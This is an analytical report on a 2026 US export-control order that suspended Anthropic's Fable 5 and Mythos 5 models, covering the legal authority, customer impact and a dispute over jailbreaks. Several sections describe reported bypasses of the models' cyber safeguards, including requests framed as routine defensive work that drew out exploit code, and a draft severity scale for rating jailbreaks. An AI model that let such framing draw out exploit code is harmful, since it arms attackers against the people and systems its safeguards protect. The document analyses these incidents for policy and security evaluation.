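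Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatures are weak evidence about the Amazon finding itself, because Moussouris acknowledged her colleagues had not yet read the report. The letter also seems to understate what the model can do without its safeguards. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced working attacks ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

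Other commentators disagreed about whether to use the word "jailbreak". The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had bypassed Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "within days". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relying on Moussouris, argued in *The Once and Future Fable 3* that there had been no jailbreak and no gain over Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. He still thought the White House must be able, with good reason, to demand that a company take such a model offline.

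### CAISI's view of the safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This judgment comes from Anthropic's post rather than a CAISI publication, and the company had a strong incentive to stress agreement at the time.

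A US official gave Axios a less flattering account, saying that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough and the company had to make more. Both accounts can be true, since CAISI could have considered the safeguards far stronger than those of other models and still wanted a known gap closed. "Extraordinarily strong" compares them with other safeguards, and does not mean they were strong enough for a model with Mythos 5's abilities.

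### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Part of the disagreement comes from Fable 5's safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic pictures requests on a scale from benign through ambiguous to harmful, and it set the classifiers' cutoff well inside the benign range, further than for any earlier model. A request that slips past the classifiers is therefore more likely to be harmless.

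Anthropic therefore adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, to narrow and universal jailbreaks. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the request falls within the safety margin or, in some cases, the ambiguous range. Even when a narrow jailbreak reaches harmful behavior, Anthropic usually considers its severity low to moderate, because its narrowness limits the attacker.

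Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. On the night of the order, it had described a "narrow" potential jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks few behaviors. "Minor" is a milder label because it also means that those behaviors do little harm.

A wide margin probably also makes minor jailbreaks more common, because the classifiers block more harmless requests that a jailbreak can then get through. Just counting Fable 5's jailbreaks would therefore make its safeguards look worse than they are.

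The exploit demonstration is harder to call minor. In a follow-up post in early July, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Repairing simple or already identified flaws counts as benign. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as "low-risk dual use", much of which Anthropic allows. But the company lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it expects to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. If Amazon's example was a working exploit, it fell into the category Anthropic expects to block, even though other models could have written it. If it was only a test that triggered a flaw to check a repair, Anthropic's description of "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is fair.

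### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The industry had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is, so neither side could appeal to one. Anthropic began drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in the July post. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

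The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a level.

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have, it scores zero on the first criterion, capability gain, and is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, for example because the model revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

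Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but one that produces the same answer today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

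The table applies the criteria to the Amazon finding. The last column is an illustrative reading of the public accounts, not a rating by Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

| Criterion | The score rises when | Illustrative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack | Low to middling: several flaws, but similar tasks |
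| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models | Mixed: simple prompting, but several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Attackers can get hold of the technique more easily | Uncertain on 12 June, high once the press had described it |

The discoverability score for Amazon's technique was uncertain at first because two of the draft's rules conflict. One gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the other gives the maximum score to a technique that is easy enough to stumble upon. On 12 June, Amazon's technique arguably fit both.

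On this reading the finding is CJS-0, almost entirely because of the first row. If an independent tester found even a small capability gain, the other three scores would also count, and the level could rise. A reviewer might also raise the level under the rule that allows this when no fix is likely soon. In June, Moussouris's view that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed would have supported that, although she thought it was a reason to leave the model alone. Anthropic's improved classifier has since weakened the case for applying the rule.

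Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, and its decisive first criterion is the argument the company had been making since 12 June, so the scale unsurprisingly favors Anthropic here. But the criterion also has independent support. On 26 June the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed its own four measures in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) and also rated a jailbreak as less severe if the abilities it unlocks are already available elsewhere. One of those measures, "depth", has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also through a long task that the model carries out by itself.

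Resilient Cyber also argued that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, and that Anthropic's four criteria do not capture this difference. It doubted that people would trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models are rated, and suggested handing the scale to an independent standards group.

### Do weaker models answer the worry?

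If other models could produce the same results, Amazon's technique probably did not make attackers more capable. Even Amazon seems to have seen a wider problem, since Jassy reportedly worried about all frontier models. Weaker models can already do damage. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration.

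The comparison is a weaker answer to the worry officials described. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A hole in safeguards can expose only what the underlying model can do. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards is much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the same hole could matter more in Fable 5.

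Anthropic's tests do not show how much of Mythos 5's extra ability the technique would unlock, because the tasks were so easy that eight other models could write the same demonstration. A better test would apply Amazon's technique to tasks at which Mythos 5 usually succeeds and Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox attacks. Anthropic's posts about the finding do not report such a test. The company said the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this may describe only what was in Amazon's report.

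### Could a small breach point to a larger one?

Small breaches sometimes grow. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers once turned a weaker universal jailbreak into an effective one. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 also grew within days.

However, finding a minor jailbreak is weak evidence that a model has a major one, because nearly every model has minor ones. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber, which suggests that this will not change. Universal jailbreaks are not rare either. UK AISI found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, according to CNAS, and the US government did not impose export controls on that model.

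Amazon's technique may also be hard to extend. Moussouris says it worked because the researchers asked for ordinary defensive help. A request to build ransomware or chain several exploits together looks much less like routine maintenance, so the classifiers have more to detect. Requests that look defensive still carry some risk. Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

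UK AISI's jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed at launch, gave officials who feared a larger breach better evidence than Amazon's report did, because it covered exploiting flaws as well as finding them. Amazon's report was a good reason to test the safeguards further, but weak evidence that Mythos 5's most dangerous abilities were accessible.

### Evidence that remains unpublished

The documents that could settle the question are not public.

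- **Amazon's report.** It would show what the exploit code did, how much of the work people did by hand, and whether the researchers tried anything that only a Mythos-class model can do.
- **The government's tests.** The NSA's assessment would show whether the agency merely reproduced the jailbreak or also found that it led to more dangerous abilities.
- **The other companies' warnings.** At least five companies besides Amazon reportedly called officials. If any of them brought a different jailbreak, Anthropic's comparison would not cover it.
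- **Anthropic's test records.** Prompts and success rates for the eight models would let outsiders check the claim on which the CJS-0 reading depends.
- **CAISI's results.** These would show what its researchers meant by "extraordinarily strong", and what they still found lacking in Anthropic's first changes.

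## Why did Anthropic remove access for every customer?

The order left Americans inside the United States free to use both models, but they lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic said on 30 June that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Most outside commentators accepted this explanation. Rozenshtein wrote that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and thezvi wrote that it had no means of checking citizenship at the time.

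The explanation is convincing for the evening of 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that its executives were still talking to officials after learning that export rules were coming, so the company had some warning. But a few hours was far too little time to check hundreds of millions of users. The explanation is less complete for the next two and a half weeks, when Anthropic could have tried to restore access for some users whose status it had confirmed.

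### Nationality and location

Online services estimate a user's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Users can easily evade this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make traffic appear to come from another country, but the check is automatic and requires no action from the user. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries before the order, according to Axios. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* calls a geographic restriction technically more straightforward than one based on nationality.

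R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that an internet connection does not reveal a person's citizenship and that the sign-up form does not ask about it. A billing address does not help much either, because a French student in Boston may have the same address as her American roommate. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed documents or their own word, and it would have had to check again if the French student later got a green card.

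The letter also required a license for Americans abroad, so Anthropic had to know its users' locations as well as their nationalities.

The order also created a problem for Anthropic's own staff, which removing customers' access did not solve. The company could look up its employees' legal status, but many of its foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs, Axios reported. Only those with US citizenship or a green card could keep using them. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

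### A worked example

Imagine a software company with 100 employees, all of whom use Fable 5. Ninety work in Texas, and eight of those are foreigners on temporary visas. The other ten work in Toronto, and two of them are American.

A rule based only on location would affect the ten people in Toronto, while one based only on nationality would affect 16 people, eight in each country. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a license to serve 18 people, including everyone in Toronto, even the two Americans, and the eight visa holders in Texas. The other 82 could legally have kept using the model.

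The company's employees ask Fable 5 questions through an internal tool, its developers use it in a coding assistant from another supplier, and an automated agent uses it to review new code every night and post comments for the whole team.

| Route to Fable 5 | What Anthropic sees | Who would need checking | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | Requests sent with one company-wide API key | Everyone who can log in to the tool | The company, from its staff records |
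| Coding assistant | Requests passed on by the supplier, perhaps through a cloud provider | Every developer with an account | The company, with the supplier blocking individual accounts |
| Automated agent | Requests that no person typed | Whoever runs the agent, and possibly everyone who reads its comments | The company, if it keeps track of those people |

When someone uses the internal tool, Anthropic sees only that a paying customer has sent a request. The customer would have to identify the 18 people and block them in its own software. It probably has the information to do this for its Texas staff, because US employers must check that new hires are allowed to work in the US. Anthropic would then have to trust that the customer had identified and blocked the right people.

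The coding assistant adds at least one more business to the chain. GitHub (2026) had offered Fable 5 in its Copilot assistant, but each business customer's administrator had to switch it on for the organization. Switching it off to block the 18 would cut off all 100 employees. To block only the 18, GitHub would need a control for individual accounts and a list of names from the company.

The agent is the hardest case because it is unclear who counts as its user. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, client advice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a deemed export could include indirect use, such as when a company's systems automatically send foreign employees' requests to the model. On that view, a visa holder whose code the agent reviews might count as a user. But R Street noted that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding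 the model's answers to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review observed that the letter targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs. An engineer in Toronto who only reads the agent's comments might therefore fall outside the order.

### Narrower options

**A US-only service** would have been the fastest to set up. Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses and asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft to do the same. This would have stopped most access from abroad, though not through VPNs. It would not have satisfied the letter, because foreigners inside the United States, such as the example's eight visa holders in Texas, could still have used the models.

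**Customer declarations** would have covered those eight people on paper. Individual users could have ticked a box to confirm that they were US citizens or green-card holders, and companies could have promised by contract to keep everyone else out. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* argues that the order would have done far less damage if Anthropic had already collected nationality data, and attributes the lack of that data to the company's privacy-conscious design. But unverified answers would have left much of the legal risk in place. The letter put the license requirement on Anthropic, and the passages quoted in the press did not state that a customer's word was enough. BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew it was breaking the rules, so a false declaration could have left Anthropic liable. The company would have wanted written assurance from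 BIS before relying on declarations.

**Identity checks** come closer to what the letter required. Anthropic already used an outside company, Persona, to collect a photo of an identity document and a selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reported that some people online speculated that Anthropic could satisfy the government by using these checks to serve only proven US citizens. This was the closest thing to a public challenge to Anthropic's claim that it had to remove access for everyone. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, replied that the checks applied to a small subset of users and were unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout.

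The existing system would not have been enough. Gizmodo noted that driver's licenses in most states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Anthropic would have had to require a US passport, a green card or similar proof. The new identity rules also covered only consumer accounts, not Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. They would not have helped the company in the example.

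Checking passports could probably have satisfied the letter for individuals inside the United States. But the system would have taken time to build, and it would have given Anthropic or its contractor a large collection of sensitive documents. In *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, privacypointers warned that providers would then take on new duties over how they store such documents and who can see them. On the night of the order, Dean Ball wrote that people should expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*).

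**Access for vetted companies** was the most practical option for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen those users and knew which organizations they worked for. An American partner could have listed the staff who were citizens or green-card holders, and Anthropic could have served only those people without a license. Anthropic did not discuss this option in either of its two statements. It would still have shut out foreign partners and any foreign engineers on American security teams, unless the government agreed to let them in. Axios reported that the letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of listed organizations, and Anthropic's own, from the license requirement for Mythos 5.

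Anthropic could also have applied for licenses through BIS's online portal, the route given in Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* notes that Anthropic would have needed licenses covering every affected foreign national to keep the models available. That might have been manageable for a few dozen partners, but not for a public product used around the world.

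With several weeks and BIS's agreement on what counted as proof, Anthropic could probably have run a smaller service for verified users in the United States. R Street therefore overstated the problem when it said that the rule on foreigners inside the country made compliance "completely impossible". But on 12 June Anthropic had neither the time nor the agreement, and it may also have seen little point in building such a service while both sides said they wanted a quick settlement.

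A complete shutdown also gave officials what they had sought earlier that day. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* set out the case that, if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

### The outage

The shutdown seems to have happened in stages. Anthropic announced it on its status page at 8:50 pm Eastern time, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud division posted a notice at 9:26 pm, and Axios reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic removed the models from its chat app, API, programming tool Claude Code and office assistant Claude Cowork.

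Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8 had more errors than usual about an hour after the shutdown notice, according to IsDown's incident list, which gives no cause. Customers switching from Fable 5 may have overloaded it, but it had also had errors four days earlier.

Customers who used the models through other companies also lost access. Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The models went offline in Microsoft's Foundry service, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot. Google Cloud lost access too, since Anthropic listed it on 30 June among the services it still had to reconnect. At that point, customers of all three clouds had no firm return date, while Anthropic's direct customers knew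 Fable 5 would return the next day.

The effect on customers depended on how their software handled a missing model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that sessions already running began to fail, while new requests fell back to another model. At the web hosting company Netlify, requests to Fable 5 failed, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify closed its incident notice after two days, although the model was still offline.

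Some programs probably made things worse by repeatedly retrying their requests. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, by tokenmixai, explained that automatic retries help with a brief server fault but are useless when a provider has withdrawn a model. The author, who works for a company that sells a service for switching between models, advised developers to send the work to Opus 4.8 instead.

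Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5, so customers who switched mainly lost quality. The technology site ServeTheHome had been making solid progress on a software project with Fable 5. *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its article on the shutdown, says the project stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the task. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend heavily on it, and the damage would probably have been much greater a few months later. Even so, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government, and other customers looked at alternative suppliers.

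### What lawyers told customers to check

Greenberg Traurig, which gave the most detailed advice, told companies to look for every route by which their systems could reach the two models, including any that nobody had deliberately set up. For instance, a program might call a general name that always points to the newest model, or a supplier might still be sending requests to Fable 5 in the background. The firm also recommended identifying which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates had access, and recording when access ended and which model the company used instead. It advised companies to check before switching that using the replacement would not break promises to customers or industry rules.

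For most companies these checks had little immediate legal value, since Anthropic had already switched the models off and the letter was addressed only to Anthropic. They were more useful as preparation for a similar order that kept a model available to Americans. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, companies could need licenses to serve foreign customers and to let foreign employees develop or maintain AI systems. It also offered a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities.

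Chamberlain Hrdlicka focused on business continuity, advising companies to list the tasks that depended on one model and confirm that a comparable alternative existed. It also wrongly told readers that no written order existed. Steptoe wrote that international law firms might one day have to decide which lawyers may use which AI tools based on citizenship instead of role.

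## Did the Commerce Department have the legal power to do this?

The department could probably require a license to send the models' weights abroad. It had a much weaker claim to restrict access for customers who only typed prompts and read answers, because BIS had long treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" and the Harvard Law Review called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", but both doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

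### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on a statute, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, and a regulation, section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries.

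The government has a good initial argument under Section 4817. Congress listed "informing a person that a license is required for export" as one way to impose an interim control, and Lutnick's letter did that. But these controls cover only technology the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. According to the text published by FindLaw, that process involves the Defense, Energy and State departments and must include a public comment period. A month after ECRA became law, the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) told clients to expect a regular interagency process led by BIS.

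Kessler, the head of BIS, claimed that the order needed no interagency review. That is defensible under section 744.22(b), which doesn't require one, but hard to reconcile with section 4817. The government could reply that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if officials first had to collect comments. But "interim" could also mean that the control applies to technology officials have already identified and lasts until they publish a full rule. Neither Harvard Law Review nor Mayer Brown mentions an earlier decision that identified AI models in this way.

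The identification process would also have made Anthropic's main defense legally relevant. Officials have to consider how a technology is developing abroad and whether US controls would limit its spread, and Anthropic said that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the Amazon researchers' results. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Section 4817 points toward the first test, while section 744.22(b) fits the second better because it requires only an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service.

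Lutnick may have cited both provisions because each fills a gap in the other. Section 744.22(b) covers only particular countries, while section 4817 has no fixed list of countries but depends on an earlier identification that section 744.22(b) does not require. Both apply only if the model is something BIS can control and a customer who uses it receives an export, reexport or transfer.

### Is a model "technology"?

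BIS has authority over physical goods, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The design of a jet engine is technology because a manufacturer needs it to build the engine. It is less clear what item a general-purpose language model is needed to develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the firm traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

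The government's best precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended license requirements for advanced AI chips worldwide and capped the number companies could send to particular countries. It also introduced controls on the unpublished weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS classified these weights as technology under a new category, 4E091 (E is its code for technology).

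Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule but had only promised to rescind and replace it, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains. Many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, nevertheless treat the rule as gone. On 17 August 2026 BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, still contained a provision on AI model weights that refers to category 4E091. The control on weights was therefore dormant when Anthropic launched Fable 5, and it is not quite right to say that no such category existed. Lutnick did not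 rely on the control, which would have required him to revive a rule that his own department had condemned.

If weights are not technology, they may still be software. Part 734 covers all items in the United States, including those not on the control list, unless an exception applies. A file of weights on an American server probably counts as an item in the United States, whether it is classed as technology or software.

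Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before counted a whole AI model as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's weights or source code. Whether a model counts as technology or software also matters for foreigners inside the United States. Giving them technology or source code (what programmers write) is a deemed export, but giving them object code (the version a computer runs) is not. If a running model is software, it looks more like object code.

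### Is answering a prompt an export?

A customer's prompt would count as an export only if the model were transmitted out of the United States or released to a foreign person inside it. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in conversation or in writing. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a customer's use of Fable 5 as a release, because the customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

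BIS's past statements support that view. When the agency rewrote these definitions in 2016, it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

BIS addressed cloud services in advisory opinions, its written answers to companies' questions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on the three opinions, which are still on the BIS website. The definition of an export was, if anything, broader then than it is today. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted any release of software in a foreign country as an export, yet BIS did not apply that to cloud access.

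The government could try to argue that the cloud opinions carry little weight, because under Part 734 companies may not rely on advisory opinions as decisions about whether an item is subject to the EAR. But the cloud opinions address a different question, which is whether an activity is an export. BIS can also change its interpretation. According to Mayer Brown, however, the letter contains no argument for a change and "appears to assume" that BIS already had the authority.

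The government's best argument is that export controls would fail in their purpose if they covered a model's weights but not its use. Companies could then sell an adversary access to everything the model can do, and a foreign intelligence officer who can use Mythos 5 to break into a network has little need for a copy of the weights.

The December 2024 version of a provision on software keys gives this argument some textual support. If a company needs a license to export a program, it also needs one to export the key that lets customers use the program they have bought. An API key, the code that gives a customer access to a model, does a similar job. The comparison is imperfect, because a software key normally unlocks a program the customer already has, while an API key identifies the customer to a service running elsewhere. The rules on encryption software also suggest that BIS uses broader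 wording when it wants a broader control. For that software, "export" includes making a program available for transfer abroad over the internet, though even there the concern is that someone abroad will obtain a copy.

The government could also argue that access lets customers copy the model through distillation, which means training a rival model on its answers. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, were doing this to its models. A release can involve "visual or other inspection", so Commerce might say that systematically questioning the model is a form of inspection that reveals the technology.

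Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and inefficiently, but BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers one. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions. It could justify action against customers who send suspicious bulk traffic, but it is a poor reason to require a license for someone who asks ten questions a day.

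### One prompt from Toronto and one from Texas

If a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to review some code, her prompt goes to a server in the United States, where the model processes it. The model's weights stay on that server, so only the answer leaves the country.

Some answers could be exports under the ordinary rules. If the model explained how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, sending that explanation to Toronto would be much like an American engineer emailing it there. Comments on a payroll program probably do not meet the EAR's definition of technology, and information that does not meet it is outside the EAR. To require a license for every answer, Commerce has to argue that letting an engineer in Toronto use the model amounts to transmitting the model to Canada.

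Her Canadian colleague, in Texas on a temporary visa, sends the same prompt. Nothing crosses a border, so the department has to rely on the deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, which requires a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review concludes that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States. The government's authority is therefore harder to defend for the Texas prompt, even though Lutnick's letter covered both engineers.

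The table assumes that the server is in the United States.

| What Commerce might control | Canadian in Toronto | Canadian in Texas on a temporary visa |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No export, because they stay on the server | No release, because the user never sees them |
| The running model, treated as software | An export only if remote use counts as a transmission abroad | Probably not a deemed export, because object code is excluded |
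| An answer containing controlled technology | An export to Canada | A deemed export to Canada |
| An ordinary answer | Probably outside the EAR | Probably outside the EAR |

### Can a rule about listed countries cover the whole world?

Section 744.22(b) applies to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two other groups of countries that include Iran and North Korea. Canada, Britain and Japan are not on the list. Yet Lutnick used the section to require a license for every destination and every foreign person.

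The government can defend this by pointing to diversion, the risk that an item sold to one customer ends up with another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers military intelligence services of the listed countries "wherever located". A Russian military intelligence officer could open an account in Toronto, or connect from Moscow through a VPN. Anthropic's explanation for the shutdown helps the government's case, since a company that cannot tell Canadians from Americans will also struggle to identify that officer. Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence supported the finding of an unacceptable risk, given what the models could reportedly do.

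But the firm called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The section lets BIS require a license for "specific exports", a phrase that doesn't naturally describe all foreign use of a model. Just Security points out that earlier is-informed letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment dealt with specific counterparties.

The rules for reviewing applications also fit the order badly. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, meaning it starts by assuming it will refuse them. That makes sense when the recipient might be Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, but not when it is a hospital in London. Section 4817 has no list of countries, but when setting the level of control, the Commerce Secretary must still consider which countries face restrictions, who would use the technology, and for what. There is little sign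 that anyone considered these factors, since the order applies the same rule to London and Pyongyang.

Harvard Law Review also objected that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. The regulation defines such a use narrowly, as developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on military equipment in support of a military intelligence service. Searching a foreign electricity company's software for flaws may not qualify. The objection is of limited help to Anthropic because the section has a separate branch for military-intelligence users. That branch applies if the item might reach the GRU, whatever the GRU would do with it.

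A narrower order, limited to the listed countries, would have been easier to defend but might have changed little. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, so officials who worried about evasion had a practical reason to go further. The order's legal weakness is that it applied worldwide, with no exception for allied governments or established companies.

### The exception for published software

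Even if Commerce won all these arguments, Anthropic could have argued that it had already published Fable 5. The EAR do not cover unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One listed example is a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the published information. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defense.

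The exception is hard to apply to the model itself. Fable 5's subscribers could buy answers, but they could not download the weights or pass the model on. Mythos 5 fits even less well, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. The exception fits open-weight models far better, since anyone can download and share them.

The exception complicates the government's theory, however. If giving a customer access releases the model, Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the general public for three days before the order. If customers never received the model, it was neither published nor exported. The government could answer that access is not publication, because someone can receive technology without being free to pass it on. BIS can also narrow the exception, as it has already done for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a firearm.

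A related limit, the Berman Amendment, protects "informational materials" from emergency economic sanctions. Congress added it to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind US sanctions. Under section 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, Commerce may not control technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. The other provision, section 744.22, has no equivalent. Harvard Law Review's statement that the EAR lack such a limit is therefore incomplete for section 4817.

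According to the Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. But the journal describes the sanctions exception for such materials as covering those that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. A court would have had to decide whether that makes the answer more like a book or a consultant's advice.

### Other legal routes

The government could have tried several other ways to restrict the models. Most were easier to justify legally but would have done less than Lutnick wanted.

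Rozenshtein considers a control on the weights alone the cleanest option. Anthropic would have needed a license to send a copy to a foreign company or place one on a foreign server. The control would also have covered foreign employees who handle the weights directly. But it would not have affected customers whose prompts go to servers in the United States, who were the people officials worried about after Amazon's report.

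Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology, such as information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the argument about release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. It also fits the security concern much better than a rule about nationality. A developer could comply by blocking the dangerous answers, as Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to do.

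This approach does not easily support a ban on all answers. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to justify a total ban as a precaution, arguing that the safeguards were not good enough to block dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled items that those answers might help someone develop. Answers that do not yet exist also look like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

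Mayer Brown proposed a published control in the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. BIS could have described the technical abilities that worried it and applied the same limits to every developer. This would have addressed much of the complaint about secrecy and unequal treatment, but not the main legal problem. Listing a model controls only its export, so BIS would still have to show that a customer who sends a prompt receives the model.

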